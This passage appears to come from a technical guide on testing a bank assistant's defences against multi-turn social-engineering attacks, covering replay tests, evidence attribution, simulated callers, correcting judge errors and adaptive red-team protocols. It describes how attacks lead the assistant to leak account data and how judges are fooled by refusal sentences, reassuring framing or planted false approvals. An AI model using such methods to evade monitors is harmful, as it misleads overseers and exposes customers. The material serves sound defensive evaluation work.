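The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. Running 200 conversations with five seeds each does not produce 1,000 independent pairs, and 50 conversations from one fraudster may provide little more information than one conversation. The bank can average the seeds within each conversation and then use a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole conversations (or whole attackers) at random, recalculates the difference each time, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error.

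### Locating the turns responsible

Replay can also show which messages led to a failure, which helps the bank decide where a mitigation should act. The bank replaces one message with something neutral, regenerates the later answers and checks whether the outcome changes. If the assistant keeps the account private without the caller's claim in exchange 5, that claim was necessary for the leak. If the leak still happens without the question about registration times, a filter for such questions would not have prevented it.

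This method also needs a baseline for noise. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a test that removed 111 passages of the assistant's own text, one at a time, from 30 conversations about ordinary tasks. In 16 cases, removing a passage changed the accuracy of the last answer by at least 25 percentage points. Random variation between reruns would produce about nine such cases by itself, so more than half of the 16 changes could have been due to chance.

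Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced one assistant answer at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements may be noise, because each conversation had about six replacements, and so several chances to improve, and because the comparison was with the recorded result instead of an unchanged rerun. To test whether replacements help merely by shortening the conversation, they also repeated the word until it matched the length of the original answers, which had almost the same effect as using it once. The tasks were harmless, such as arithmetic and coding, but the same check would be useful for attacks.

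Subramanian and colleagues applied neutral replacement to a large set of attacks. Their dataset, MTAG-Bench (multi-turn attribution for guardrails), contains 4,167 conversations. Its core is 1,217 attacks and 1,217 harmless counterparts about the same scenarios, averaging nearly 18 turns. Another 587 conversations are hard negatives reserved for testing. In some conversations, an automated attacker reacted to Llama 3 8B's answers. In the rest, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote all the user messages in advance, and Qwen2.5 32B answered them.

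In each attack, Subramanian and colleagues selected up to four user messages around or before the first unsafe answer. They replaced a whole message, or one passage within it, with neutral text such as a request to summarise the discussion. Then they regenerated the later answers, and a judge scored how unsafe they were on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop of at least 0.40 counted as strong evidence that the replaced text had contributed, and a drop of at least 0.25 but less than 0.40 counted as weak evidence. They discarded any trial in which an unchanged rerun didn't reproduce the stored conversation exactly.

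They found at least one such passage in 638 of the 1,217 attacks. Changing one passage at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If the caller mentions the form in two messages, removing either mention may change nothing, even though removing both would prevent the leak. *Causal Agent Replay* addresses this with Shapley values, which average the effect of removing a step over many combinations of other steps. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the method samples them within a fixed budget.

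### MTAG-Probe

Locating evidence by replay requires many reruns per conversation, so Subramanian and colleagues trained a classifier, MTAG-Probe, to predict the result. Despite its name, it reads the text, not the target model's activations. Like the Zscaler detector, it has two levels, but it scores each user message and each token as well as the whole conversation. It can use the assistant's answers as context but never marks them as evidence, so it can't locate a failure that began with the assistant's own mistake.

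MTAG-Probe's message-level F1 score was 63.6%. The target model scored 35.6% when prompted to identify the evidence, and a separate language model used as a safety judge scored 39.5%. The two language models mostly erred by marking too many messages. In conversations without labelled evidence, they marked at least one message in 99.3% and 94.7% of cases, respectively, compared with 28.7% for MTAG-Probe. The safety judge was almost as good as MTAG-Probe at picking the single most important message, scoring 83% compared with 85%.

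The F1 score of 91.5% for passages within messages is less impressive than it looks, because marking every character as evidence would score about 90% on a closely related subset of the test data. In that subset, 82.4% of the assessed characters belonged to evidence. MTAG-Probe was also sensitive to wording, and its message-level F1 fell from 61.9% to 46.9% when Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased the user's messages.

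Two people then read all 182 attacks in the test set and marked the essential user messages before seeing what MTAG-Probe had highlighted. Both considered the outcome at least partly unsafe in 117 conversations, only one did in 17, and neither did in 48, so about a quarter of the supposed failures were doubtful. Both people confirmed 84.2% of the attacks for which replay had found strong evidence, compared with 41.9% of those where a language model had only confirmed the unsafe label. This is a good reason to label data by replay where a team has the resources.

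In 116 of the 117 confirmed failures, MTAG-Probe highlighted at least one message from each person's list of essential messages. A simpler method, which hides each message in turn and measures the drop in a classifier's score, did so in 83. MTAG-Probe succeeded in all 33 cases where the two methods differed, so the exact McNemar probability is 2 × 0.5<sup>33</sup>, or about two in ten billion. But the measure is lenient, because one match with each person's list was enough. On average, about 76% of the messages that MTAG-Probe highlighted were on at least one person's list.

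### The replay test with evidence removed

Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether removing the highlighted evidence changed the target model's behaviour. For each of the 182 attacks, they deleted the 15% of the user's words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest, kept the other user text fixed and regenerated the answers. In one control arm, they deleted the same number of words at random. In another, they deleted words that matched a list of alarming terms and phrases, to check whether MTAG-Probe had merely found suspicious vocabulary. In a fourth arm, they left the conversation unchanged. All four arms used the same three seeds.

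A conversation was eligible if the unchanged replay ended in an unsafe answer. The judge that helped build the dataset found 99 eligible conversations, but an independent judge, Gemma 4 31B, found only 51. The table gives the share of eligible conversations that became safe.

| Words deleted | Final answer, dataset judge | Final answer, independent judge | All later answers, dataset judge | All later answers, independent judge |
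|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe's selection | 84.3% | 84.3% | 55.8% | 70.4% |
| Random selection | 49.5% | 43.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| Alarming words | 33.5% | 39.9% | 28.8% | 40.3% |

The 84.3% figure applies to 54% or 28% of the attacks, depending on the judge. Some of the others may have produced their harmful answer earlier in the conversation, and some were probably never failures. Both judges gave 84.3%, but on different groups of conversations, so the match is weaker evidence for the figure than it appears.

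Random deletion alone made about half of the final answers safe, perhaps because it damaged the request or because the failures were fragile. Case selection also contributes. A conversation was eligible only if its unchanged run failed, so any other run would tend to look better, even if only the seed changed. The random arm has the same advantage, so the difference between the two arms is more informative than the 84.3%. This difference was 35 percentage points with the dataset judge and 41 with the independent one, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. Deleting alarming words worked no better than random deletion on the final answer, so suspicious vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

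The outcome measure affected the results almost as much as the wording did. With the dataset judge, the success rate fell from 84.3% to 55.8% when all later answers had to be safe. This suggests that the target model often gave a harmful answer before ending on a harmless one.

None of this tests a mitigation that an operator could deploy. MTAG-Probe selected the words after the attack, with access to the complete conversation, including the unsafe answers, while a live monitor has to act with only the conversation so far. Deleting the most incriminating 15% of a user's words may also remove the request itself, in which case a safe answer would be expected. The replay covered only attacks, so it doesn't show how similar deletions would affect an honest customer's questions.

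The study's design applies to other settings much better than its numbers do. A bank that tests a warning triggered by its monitor could add a control arm that shows the same warning equally often but at random points. If both arms prevent as many leaks, the warning may work, but using the monitor to time it adds nothing. The bank could also use two judges and report both the worst later answer and the final one. Subramanian and colleagues reported how few cases were eligible, and the bank should report its number too.

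### Why fixed user messages can mislead

Keeping the user's messages fixed makes the arms easy to compare, but real users react to the answers they get. Suppose the mitigation checks the register in exchange 5, and the assistant replies that it can't find a form. The recorded message 6 still asks for "those details", although the assistant has not described any. A real caller would probably claim the form was lost in the post, ask to speak to someone else, or give up.

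*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn research, distinguishes static tests, where future messages are fixed, from interactive ones, where they depend on the model's answers. A replay with fixed user messages lies between the two, because the model can give new answers but the user's messages don't adapt to them. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) notes that a recorded "yes" or "that one" can stop making sense if the assistant asks a different question. Real users often react to the assistant's answers. According to *PersonaForge* (2026), they explicitly corrected the assistant in 38.7% of the multi-turn sessions it analysed.

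*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on ordinary tasks such as planning a trip. On 200 matched cases, models passed 35.0% with recorded user messages and 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to their replies. The averages are close, but there were large differences in individual cases. For tasks that one model had passed and another had failed, Chen and colleagues gave each model the user messages recorded with the other.

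| Material reused from the other model | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Changes when a model reused its own material |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole dialogue before the last answer | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Recorded messages therefore partly reflect the assistant they answered. In a mitigation test, that is the unmitigated assistant, so the messages suit the unchanged arm well but fit the mitigated arm less and less as its answers diverge. A mitigation usually changes an assistant less than replacing the whole model does, so the distortion should be smaller than in this table, but it affects only the mitigated arm.

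The distortion probably makes mitigations against attackers look more effective than they are, because a recorded attacker never rephrases a request after a new refusal. It can also make them look less effective. If a fraudster would have given up after the register check, the replay still sends the remaining messages, which gives the assistant more chances to fail.

The first regenerated answer avoids this problem, since both arms respond to a message that the user really wrote. Later answers show only how the assistant would behave if the user sent the same messages despite the changed answer. Li, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results likewise exclude any effect of the user adapting to a changed answer. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the next answer, and in early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were estimating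 how often misbehaviour occurs in ordinary ChatGPT use, where few users are trying to get round a block.

### Simulated users

The usual remedy is to let a language model play the user in both arms. In TurnFlow's simulator, a language model first reads the assistant's answer and notes what it asked, provided or got wrong. Fixed rules then decide what the user does next, such as supplying a missing fact or objecting, and a language model writes the message in the user's style. Because the rules are fixed, the simulated user treats different assistants alike, and a tester can inspect each decision. When Chen and colleagues replaced the language model behind the simulator, no tested model's pass rate changed by more than 4%.

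For the bank, the simulated caller would need the real caller's apparent goal, the facts the caller had revealed, and rules for what to do after a refusal. It should not be given any information about which arm it is in. Testing the mitigation against an attacker who studies it for weak points requires a separate test.

Simulated users have errors of their own. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and uniform, and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, so assistants succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the bias varied with difficulty. Tests with simulated users underestimated assistants' performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult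 ones. The simulated users also exposed different failures from those real people encountered, and were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

A simulated caller who is too cooperative could make a weak mitigation look strong by accepting the first refusal. In a harmless conversation, such a caller could also make a mistaken block look less disruptive than it would be, because the simulated daughter would patiently answer every extra question while a real one might hang up.

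The bank can check its simulator against real conversations before relying on it. It takes recorded conversations in which the assistant refused a request, cuts them off just after the refusal, and lets the simulated caller continue. The share of simulated callers who rephrase, change their story or leave should be close to the share of real callers who did so. If it isn't, the bank can adjust the rules and repeat the check on conversations it hasn't used yet.

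Both kinds of replay are worth running. Suppose the mitigation reduces leaks from 70 to 20 with fixed messages, but only from 70 to 45 with a simulated caller. The bank should then read the 25 or more conversations in which only the simulated caller succeeded. If the caller got the data in a way that a real person plausibly could have, the lower estimate of the mitigation's effect is safer to use. If the simulator invented facts that the caller could not have known, such as the elderly woman's security code, the bank should correct the simulator and run the test again.

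## Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

The result of a replay test depends on how accurately the judge, usually a second language model, classifies the new answers. If the judge misses leaks or flags harmless answers, the measured failure rates will be wrong. If it makes more errors in one arm than in the other, the test can show an improvement that never happened.

### What the judge should read and decide

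To classify an answer, the judge needs:

- the policy, such as the rule that only the account holder or a registered helper may receive account data
- the harmful goal, here obtaining another customer's data
- the relevant history, including earlier disclosures and what the register says about the caller
- the answer itself

The bank should then ask three separate questions. Did the assistant refuse any part of the request? Does the answer contain anything useful for the harmful goal? Together with the earlier answers, does it give the caller everything needed for that goal? A fixed rule can turn the replies to these questions into a verdict. For example, if the bank counts any disclosed balance as a leak, an apology before the balance doesn't change the verdict.

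A judge that gives only one overall verdict can easily mistake a harmful answer for a safe one if the answer includes a refusal. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, added one refusal sentence before harmful answers and left the harmful text unchanged. This changed the verdicts of three general language models used as judges in 39% to 88% of cases. A mitigation that only makes the assistant sound more cautious could therefore appear to work.

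The wording of the criterion also affects the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, September 2026) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5 7B, on 493 medical conversations, each with one written criterion. For each conversation, a language model wrote one response meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the judge assessed each response separately. The judge accepted only the response meant to meet the criterion in 186 pairs, accepted only the one meant to violate it in 88, and gave both the same verdict in the other 219. It correctly classified about 59% of the responses meant to meet the criterion and 60% of those meant to violate it, where guessing would give 50%.

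Bagaria and colleagues also kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for another. When it didn't change, the judge had mostly marked both the criterion and its opposite as unmet. A classifier given only the criterion's text, without the response, could often predict the verdict. Some of this predictability may be legitimate, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, but that can't explain why the verdict usually stayed the same when the criterion was reversed.

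These figures probably overstate the problem for stronger judges. Qwen2.5 7B is a small, older model. The model that wrote the responses was no larger, so some responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, despite a manual check. The judge also seems to have run at temperature 1, so some verdicts may have changed at random. The bank can still easily copy the test by removing the account data from an answer that leaks it and checking that the verdict changes, then reversing the question and checking again.

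Long policies cause another kind of error. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 318 simulated customer-service conversations in which the assistant sometimes broke its company's guidelines. For each answer, the judge had to decide which guideline applied and whether the answer violated it. The table shows the results for healthcare. A conversation counts as correct only if the judge made no mistakes in it.

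| Judge | Compliant answers judged correctly | Violations detected | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4% | 94.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3% | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 77.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 15.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.3% | 26.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, retrained as a judge | 87.1% | 88.7% | 45.7% |

The scores for whole conversations are low partly because errors on single answers add up. A judge that is correct on 92% of answers, with independent errors, gets every answer right in only 26% of 16-answer conversations. The benchmark is also deliberately difficult, because Yang and colleagues kept violations that another model had missed.

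They conclude that judges are too strict with compliant answers and too lenient with violations. The claim about strictness is weaker than it sounds, because a manual review of GPT-5's errors on compliant answers found that only 12% came from an overly strict reading. Another 57% consisted of choosing the wrong guideline, sometimes with the right verdict. Choosing the wrong guideline also accounted for 70% of the missed violations. The bank can avoid much of this by giving the judge only the relevant rule instead of the complete policy manual.

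Qwen3 8B was retrained on 1,400 examples about airlines, yet it also detected violations in healthcare and insurance better than GPT-5 did. A bank with enough labelled examples might therefore do well with its own small judge.

### Separate scores or a side-by-side comparison

The judge can score each answer alone, or read the answers from both arms and choose the safer one. A direct comparison is better at detecting small differences, but it doesn't measure how often the harmful event occurred. If the assistant discloses the account number and balance in the unchanged arm and only the account number in the mitigated arm, the judge will prefer the mitigated answer, although the caller obtained protected data both times.

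A comparison also makes differences in style more noticeable, and the order of the answers can affect the choice. For its main result, the bank should therefore score each answer alone. It can add a comparison to find out whether the remaining leaks have become less serious. In that case, it should run each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

### Why the judge should be a separate model

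The judge should read the transcript as a document and not take part in the conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions for which another model had given a different answer. When a user's follow-up message presented that answer with its reasoning, the models adopted it in 56.1% of cases on average. When both answers appeared side by side in a new prompt, they adopted it in 43.6%. Only GPT-4o mini adopted it more often in the side-by-side format. When the user's message asserted the other answer without giving reasons, the models adopted it in 84.5% of cases on average.

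The side-by-side format also led to slightly better decisions, but the models still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in about 31% of cases on average. Each question had one right answer, and every model was reviewing its own earlier answer. The study therefore supports moving the judge out of the conversation, but it doesn't show how an independent judge would perform.

A judge from the target model's own family may have had similar training, so it may fail to recognise the same harmful answers. The evidence for this is thin. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a Gemma model and a Mistral model judged answers to biology questions from another Gemma model and a Qwen model. Both judges underestimated the Gemma model's accuracy and were worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than the Qwen model's, so the Gemma judge did not favour its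 own family. Using a judge from a different family is a sensible precaution, but the bank still has to measure the judge's errors.

### Checking the judge against human labels

To measure these errors, people label a sample of answers without knowing the judge's verdicts or the arm each answer came from. Suppose the bank's reviewers label 200 answers, half of them unsafe:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
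|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Reviewers: safe | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

The judge's labels match the reviewers' on 185 of 200 answers (92.5%). The judge marks 90% of unsafe answers as unsafe (its sensitivity) and 95% of safe answers as safe (its specificity).

Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement for chance. The reviewers mark 50% of the answers as unsafe and the judge marks 47.5%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.5 × 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.525 = 50% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

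κ = (0.925 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.85.

Agreement and kappa both depend on how many answers are unsafe. If only 100 of 2,000 answers were unsafe, the same judge would flag 90 of them and 95 of the 1,900 safe ones, which would raise agreement to 94.8% and lower kappa to 0.61. A useless judge that marked everything as safe would reach 95% agreement, with a kappa of 0. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of unsafe answers, so their sum minus 1, known as Youden's *J*, is 0.85 in both samples.

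The sample needs both safe and unsafe answers. For example, the GPT-5 test in *Guarding the Guardrails* included only dialogues in which a jailbreak had succeeded, 91 in total. GPT-5 detected 78.0% of them with a taxonomy of techniques in its prompt and 65.9% without one. With the taxonomy, it detected 13 attacks that it had missed without it, and missed two that it had detected. Chance alone would rarely produce this difference (an exact probability of about 0.7%). But the test included no harmless dialogues, so the taxonomy may also have made GPT-5 suspicious of harmless users. The test also measured how well GPT-5 recognises attempts, which is little evidence of how well it would recognise a leak.

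In the paper, false alarms count as less serious than misses, which may be reasonable for a detector. But in a mitigation test, false alarms make the mitigation look less effective than it is. With 95% specificity, the judge will mark about 5% of answers as unsafe even if the mitigation works perfectly.

The reviewers must also label the same unit that the bank reports. If the judge scores three later answers in each conversation and the bank keeps the worst verdict, a specificity of 95% per answer could fall to about 86% per conversation (0.95³).

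### Correcting the failure rate

If *t* is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge's unsafe verdicts come from two groups. It correctly marks a share *t* × sensitivity, and wrongly marks a share (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity). The observed rate is therefore

observed rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

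Suppose the judge marks 40% of the unchanged replays and 10% of the mitigated ones as unsafe. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rates are 0.35/0.85 = 41.2% and 0.05/0.85 = 5.9%. The raw rates understated the effect of the mitigation because false alarms account for roughly half of the 10%.

The formula can also give a negative result, such as −2.4% for an observed rate of 3%. This usually means the sample is small or the judge has a lower false-alarm rate in this arm than on the bank.

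Gao recommends correcting attack success rates for the judge's precision. That removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successful attacks the judge missed, so the bank would also have to divide by recall (sensitivity). This matters for the judges Gao tested on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged too many answers. The three general language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. At a recall of 0.06, an attack that always succeeded would appear to succeed 6% of the time.

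### Why each arm needs its own check

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors in both arms, but a mitigation can easily change those errors. Suppose the mitigation makes the assistant begin its answers with warnings and refer to account data less directly, and the judge's sensitivity in the mitigated arm falls to 0.60. The same observed rate of 10% then corresponds to a true rate of 0.05/0.55 = 9.1%, about 1.5 times as high as 5.9%.

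A mitigation could even appear to work without preventing any leaks. Suppose the true rate is 30% in both arms, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 in the unchanged arm to 0.60 in the mitigated arm. The judge will then mark 30.5% of the unchanged replays and 21.5% of the mitigated ones as unsafe. If the bank uses the unchanged arm's error rates to correct both results, it will estimate true rates of 30% and 19.4% and wrongly conclude that the mitigation prevented more than a third of the leaks.

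Changes like this occur in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges validated on one model's answers do worse on answers from other models and defences.

In Fiedler's biology test, sharing one set of error rates made a comparison worse than no correction at all. The Gemma model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the Qwen model. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

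| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Statistical correction cannot make up for a judge that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for the Qwen model and only 0.09 for the Gemma model. The correction divides by *J*, so a value of 0.09 magnifies any error about elevenfold. PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them, at least identified the better model, but its interval still excluded the true difference.

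A shared correction can mislead even when a test finds no difference in *J* between the arms. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the interval for that difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction stays valid when the share of correct answers differs between the test and labelled sets, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. This condition explains why the paper seems to contradict Fiedler's result. In a mitigation test, both the share of correct answers and the error rates can change, so the bank needs human labels from each arm. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, along with the difference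 in *J*.

### The margin of error and the number of labels

A corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the bank also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample. Lee and colleagues use a formula that includes this uncertainty. If the judge marks a share *o* of *n* answers as unsafe, *t* is the corrected rate, and reviewers have labelled *m*<sub>u</sub> unsafe and *m*<sub>s</sub> safe answers, the variance of *t* is approximately

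[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*<sub>s</sub> + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*<sub>u</sub>]/*J*²,

where *Se* is sensitivity and *Sp* is specificity. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. With 200 replays and 200 labels per arm, half of them unsafe, the bank would get:

| Arm | Observed rate | Margin ignoring judge errors | Corrected rate | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
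| Unchanged | 40% | ±6.8 points | 41.2% | ±9.0 points |
| Mitigated, sensitivity 0.60 | 10% | ±4.2 points | 9.1% | ±10.5 points |

The reduction is 32 points, plus or minus about 14 if we treat the arms as independent. The mitigation clearly helped, but the remaining failure rate could be between almost zero and nearly 20%.

Lee and colleagues also adjust this formula slightly for small samples. In 10,000 simulated tests for each of 21 true rates, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never did, except at a few true rates. Lee and colleagues write that in one example about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. But their formula gives an interval of about 13 points for 100 labels of each kind, so the bank would need nearly 200 of each.

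The choice of answers to label also matters. When few answers are unsafe, most of the uncertainty about the judge is about how often it raises false alarms. Another 300 labeled safe answers would cut the mitigated arm's margin from 10.5 to 8.5 points, while another 300 labeled unsafe answers would cut it only to 10.4. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

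But the bank can't choose unsafe answers before it knows which ones they are. At a failure rate of 9.1%, reviewers would have to read about 220 randomly chosen answers to find 20 unsafe ones. With those 220 labels alone, the bank could estimate the failure rate to within 3.8 points, much more precisely than with the corrected verdicts. So if the mitigation works well, direct human labelling may be the best way to measure the remaining failures.

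### When a model judge is worth using

A judge is most useful when there are many answers to assess. If the bank replays 200 conversations in two arms with five seeds and scores three later answers in each, it has 6,000 answers to classify, which would take reviewers 300 hours at three minutes each. A judge can also apply the same written instructions to every answer, and the bank can repeat the whole assessment after changing a definition. Reviewers get tired and disagree with each other, but a judge's verdicts can also vary between runs, so Yang and colleagues averaged four runs per conversation.

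Lee and colleagues work out when using human labels to correct a judge, given a very large number of judge answers, produces a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the judge has the advantage when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 0.90, the range shrinks to between 17% and 83%, and if both are below about 0.85, the judge never has the advantage. None of seven judges was accurate enough to have the advantage on a test of which chatbot answers people preferred, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

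The bank doesn't have to choose between the two. PPI++ combines them as follows:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + *λ* × (judge's rate in all answers − judge's rate in the labelled sample).

Suppose reviewers find 9% of a random sample unsafe, and the judge marks 10.5% of the same sample and 10% of all answers as unsafe. The sample evidently contained slightly more suspicious answers than the full set, so the estimate should be a little below 9%. The best value of *λ* here is about 0.5, which gives 8.75%. If the judge is poor, *λ* approaches zero and the estimate relies on the reviewers alone.

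With very many judged answers, this method would reduce the human labels needed for a given margin by about 73% in the unchanged arm, where the judge is accurate and failures are common, but by only about 28% in the mitigated arm. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI-type estimates become biased if the labelled answers have a different failure rate from the rest, so the labels must again come from a random sample of the same arm.

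### Text that influences the judge

The judge reads text that an attacker wrote, and some of it may be aimed at the judge. A caller might claim that the bank has approved the disclosure, or include instructions for assessing the conversation. Red teamers have sometimes fooled the cross-account monitor described earlier by planting false approvals. An attacker may also get the target model to present harmful content in a reassuring way. When Gao surrounded harmful answers with harmless framing, each of the general language models changed its verdict in 57% to 100% of cases. The classifier trained for the task was much more robust.

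The bank can reduce this risk by marking the transcript as material to assess and telling the judge to ignore any instructions or claims of approval in it. The judge should accept a claim of authority only if the register supports it, and should quote the passage its verdict depends on so that a reviewer can check it. For simple events, ordinary software may be harder to mislead than the judge. For example, a program can search the answer for the elderly woman's real account number, and reassuring text won't change the result.

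None of this guarantees that the judge will resist an attack, so the bank should test whether it does. It can take answers with known labels, add several kinds of misleading text without changing the harmful content, and count how many verdicts change. The bank should measure sensitivity separately on these altered answers, because a judge that catches 90% of ordinary leaks may catch a much smaller share of disguised ones.

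### Judge updates and panels of judges

A provider can update the judge without the bank noticing. If the true failure rate is 5.9% and the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the observed rate rises from 10% to 14.7%, and the mitigation seems to have become less effective. The bank should therefore score both arms with the same fixed version of the judge. After an update, as Fiedler explains, the bank can run the new version on answers that people have already labelled instead of collecting new labels. It does need new labels if the target model or the mitigation changes, since the old answers may no longer resemble the current ones.

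Combining several judges can reduce random errors. If three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 and their errors are independent, a majority vote has a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 99.3%. As with staged monitors, this gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are plausible, because the refusal sentence misled all three general models in Gao's results. A panel that includes a trained classifier or a simple software check is likely to make more varied errors than three similar language models.

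The bank should validate the panel's combined verdict as it would a single judge's, with separate labels for each arm. Reviewers can start with the answers on which the judges disagree. In the replay test with deleted words, one judge found 99 of 182 unchanged conversations unsafe and another found only 51, a gap too large for voting to settle. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, just as they do for conversations that a monitor passes.

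## Testing against attackers who adapt and users who mean no harm

A mitigation should pass a replay of known attacks before the bank tests it further, because one that can't stop those is unlikely to stop new ones. But passing is weak evidence of protection. The bank may have adjusted the mitigation until it stopped those particular attacks, and a recorded caller can't change tactics after being blocked, as a real caller could.

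Many published evaluations also test only known attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors that use a model's internal signals, but it covers only published jailbreak prompts and excludes attackers who work around the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences by adapting to each one.

### A protocol for adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, people or a language model play the attacker against the working system and choose each message after reading the previous answer. The bank should write down the rules before it starts:

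1. Keep whole attack families, and some of the goals, away from the people who tune the mitigation.
2. Fix the attacker's budget, for example at 50 conversations per goal and 12 exchanges per conversation.
3. Give the attacker what a real caller gets, which means answers and block messages but no risk scores or logs. If callers can edit messages or open several chats, the attacker can too.
4. Run the same attackers with the same budget against the system without the mitigation.
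5. Count success per attempt and per goal, and report both at several budgets up to the limit.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to test several attack families. It compares the open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Each attack had ten steps to reach each of 200 harmful goals.

| Kind of attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success after safety training |
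|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the prompt | 98% | 75% |
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% |
| Text computed from the model's weights | 36% | 67% |

A team that tested only with rewritten prompts would have reported a clear improvement, even though anyone with the model's weights could now break it much more easily. The comparison used only single prompts on one pair of small models, so the size of the effect may differ in conversations. TurnGate had a similar weakness, missing more than twice as many attacks on a subject left out of its training.

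If the team changes the mitigation in response to results on a held-out attack family, that family becomes development data, and the next test needs a different held-out family.

An attacker who knows how the defence works is a harder test of it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives its simulated attackers this knowledge and identifies the one defence for which an adaptive test was too expensive. The bank could also test against informed attackers, because former staff may know the design and a patient caller can infer parts of it. It should report these results separately from those for attackers without this knowledge.

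### Counting effort as well as success

Suppose an attacker tries 100 goals at the bank with up to 50 conversations each, stops at the first success on each goal, and reaches 30 goals with 4,000 conversations in total. The success rate is 30% per goal and 0.75% per attempt. *TRACE* divides the average effort per goal by the success rate to get the expected effort per success, here 40/0.3, or about 133 conversations. If the same attacker reaches all 100 goals in 500 conversations without the mitigation, each success takes 5 conversations, so the mitigation has increased the effort per success about 27-fold.

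However, this ratio depends on the budget. The attacker spent 3,500 of the 4,000 conversations on the 70 goals it never reached. If the budget were 500 conversations per goal and the attacker reached no more goals, the ratio would rise to about 1,183 conversations per success with the same mitigation. A curve of the share of goals reached after 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 attempts is more informative. For TurnGate, reporting only the smallest budget would have hidden how far attack success rose with more attempts.

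Ehghaghi and colleagues plot attack success against computation instead of attempts. One attack reached 99% of its goals on a small Qwen2.5 model and 97% on a larger one, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to reach half of them on the larger model. Part of that difference is the extra computation a larger model uses to answer, which an attacker using the bank's chat doesn't pay for. The bank would do better to count the attacker's time, accounts and money.

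### Success over repeated attempts

If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. This assumes that every goal is equally difficult. The table shows the share of goals reached for three sets of goals with the same average chance of success.

| Chance per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 50 |
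|---|---|---|---|
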